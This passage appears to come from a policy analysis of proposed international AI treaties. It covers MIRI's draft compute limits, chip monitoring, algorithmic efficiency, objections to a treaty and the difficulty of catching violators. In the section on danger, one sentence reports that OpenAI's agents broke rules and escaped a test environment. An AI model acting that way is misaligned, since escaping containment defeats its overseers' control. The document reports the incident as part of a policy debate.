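| Red lines call | A banned use or behaviour | Obey the ban and accept audits | National regulators and an international body | Set by national law |
| MIRI draft | Large chip clusters, and training above 10^22 operations | Declare chips, seek approval, and never exceed 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
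| Pacing the Frontier | None yet | US government helps develop tools for pacing | None yet | None yet |

### What exists and what needs research

Scher and colleagues believe governments could start with existing tools, mainly people at the sites. Several parts of the plan would be difficult or need years of work.

| Task | State of the tools, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Feasible, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and the machines that produce them |
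| Finding existing chips | Easy for sites with 100,000 chips, probably manageable for 10,000, unclear for 1,000 and hard below 100 |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Possible with inspectors and slow network cables, since training needs much faster connections between chips |
| Monitoring chips remotely | Two to five years of research to make the mechanisms secure against governments |
| Checking what a running model is used for | Unclear, and harder as models improve |
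| Detecting banned research | Interviews and informants may reveal large projects, but small groups are harder to find |

The fifth task has become more urgent since the draft appeared. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they concentrated on preventing new training. By June 2026, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If models that companies already have can speed up the search for better ones, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues warned would require more invasive controls.

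They also admit that the political will for the full agreement does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### When algorithms improve

A limit on computing power assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that many of them used far less, and that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's computing needs.

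California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the year's Claude models apparently fall below its threshold. The law would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained one larger model. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower and would probably have covered most of those Claude models.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user fairly replied that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but not all, so the strongest may have used more, but this doesn't remove the problem.

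Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^24 in early 2031. A treaty could keep up by lowering its limit by the same factor each year. After four years, a limit that started at 10^24 would be about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 H100s can reach in nine days. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters of only a handful of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers.

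MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient or chips more powerful. It would allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, but researchers who used to work on banned subjects could be interviewed and have their employment monitored. The research ban is probably the hardest part to accept, because it would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and in the United States it might violate the First Amendment. MIRI points out that American law already treats some nuclear research as secret from the moment someone produces it, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

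Pachocki suggested a different measure in November 2026. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms also reduce loss, so a company could not get around these limits by training more efficiently.

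*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own figures, including those for three unreleased models. 机器之心 notes that the latest of these was well ahead of anything the company had on sale. A treaty that applied only at release would not cover any of the three. But a limit on loss would leave out the second stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. An outsider would also need access to the raw model to check the loss.

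Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further figures that companies could disclose: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check such figures from inside its offices. None of these figures is used as a limit yet, but a rule that slowed development when AI did most of the research would address the danger more directly than a rule based on a count of operations.

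### The case against a treaty

The US government is willing to talk to China about AI, but it told the Security Council that it opposes any new structure for global governance. President Trump promoted "super intelligence" at the UN in the same week that other leaders called for safeguards there, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026). American officials see AI as a source of growth and national power that excessive rules could destroy. The United States would also lose more from a treaty than most countries would. Scher and colleagues accept that, under their plan, it would give up its lead and might expose sensitive information to inspectors.

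Others object that each state should control AI on its own territory, where its citizens can vote out a government that gets the rules wrong. Smaller countries have good reason to raise this objection to MIRI's draft, because its Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus. At the start, the United States and China could therefore change Brazil's or Kenya's obligations without Brazil's or Kenya's consent. A treaty could avoid this by letting each member accept or reject amendments, but changes would then take years, and the limits might need updating every few months.

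In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue for something much smaller than a binding treaty. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly, share how they test and control models, and discuss a short list of problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons and faulty advice that could damage infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up, and the talks would exclude export controls and pressure on China to restrict its open models. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on who attended, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

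MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries should not aim for a binding treaty, "or even shared norms". They believe trust has to come first, and cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country affirmed a policy it already favoured. Their approach could begin at once and would expose few secrets. But it would give neither country a way to check what the other said, and companies would have no new duty to tell their own government anything. They also thought a crisis-management mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Ten weeks later, the two governments agreed to an incident channel, so somewhat more was possible than the pair expected.

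Critics also suspect that large companies support strict rules because small rivals cannot afford to follow them. Supporters of open models published a letter in July 2026 defending what they called a long tradition of building on existing technologies. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign the letter but wrote three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

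The suspicion that a treaty would favour the largest companies has some basis. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep selling models they had already trained above the limit, while a newcomer could not train an equivalent. A university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to satisfy inspectors from two governments. But the largest companies would lose their most valuable activity, training the next frontier model. Licences and expensive audits are more likely to protect them from competition than a ban that applies to everyone.

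### How great the danger is

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for far smaller risks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower figure, and all of these estimates are opinions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke rules and got out of a test environment, but this does not come close to showing that models could wipe out humanity.

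According to Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, sceptics reply that the case for a pause depends on a series of doubtful assumptions, that regulating something nobody has built is backwards, and that defenders need experience with powerful models. Anthropic's project to find and fix weaknesses that its Mythos model could exploit supports the last point. MacCarthy and Schonander report that 150 organisations in 15 countries have joined it.

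But those organisations had time to fix the weaknesses partly because Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. The sceptics are right that people learn from working with strong models, and the example also shows why a delay can help. It does not settle whether governments should stop companies from training such models. MIRI replies that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, so a limit imposed only after proof of danger may come too late.

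### Whether cheats would be caught

A treaty would endanger a country that obeyed it while a rival cheated. The red lines organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that enemies can cooperate, but the Soviet Union helped create that treaty and then violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, which a treaty on AI would need from the start.

Inspectors would be more likely to find large projects than small ones. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to complete 10^26 operations, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, two years later about 1,100 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and it is unclear whether agencies could find a cluster that small. A training run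 just over the draft's limit of 10^24 operations would be even harder to catch, because 1,000 H100s could finish it in under two weeks.

Supporters can reply that a violator would have to hide a building, divert chips from a closely watched supply chain, recruit skilled researchers and keep all of them quiet, even though anyone who talked would be offered asylum. Together, these checks would probably expose a large project. They would be much less likely to expose a small team with a better algorithm, so confidence in a treaty would depend heavily on whether the research ban worked.

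### A treaty without the United States or China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else might catch up within a couple of years. A treaty that left out both countries would cover almost none of the companies at the frontier.

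The red lines organisers point out that smaller countries have created binding treaties without the great powers, including the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. The landmine treaty achieved a good deal because its members had mines to give up, and they have destroyed tens of millions of them. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty. An AI treaty among countries with few frontier models would be more like the nuclear treaty, because its members would have little to give up.

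Smaller countries have some influence over AI that they lack over nuclear weapons. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands endorsed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. In principle, a group of such countries could refuse to supply anyone who rejected inspections. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence. Smaller countries could more easily require disclosure from companies that want to sell AI services to their citizens, as the EU already does.
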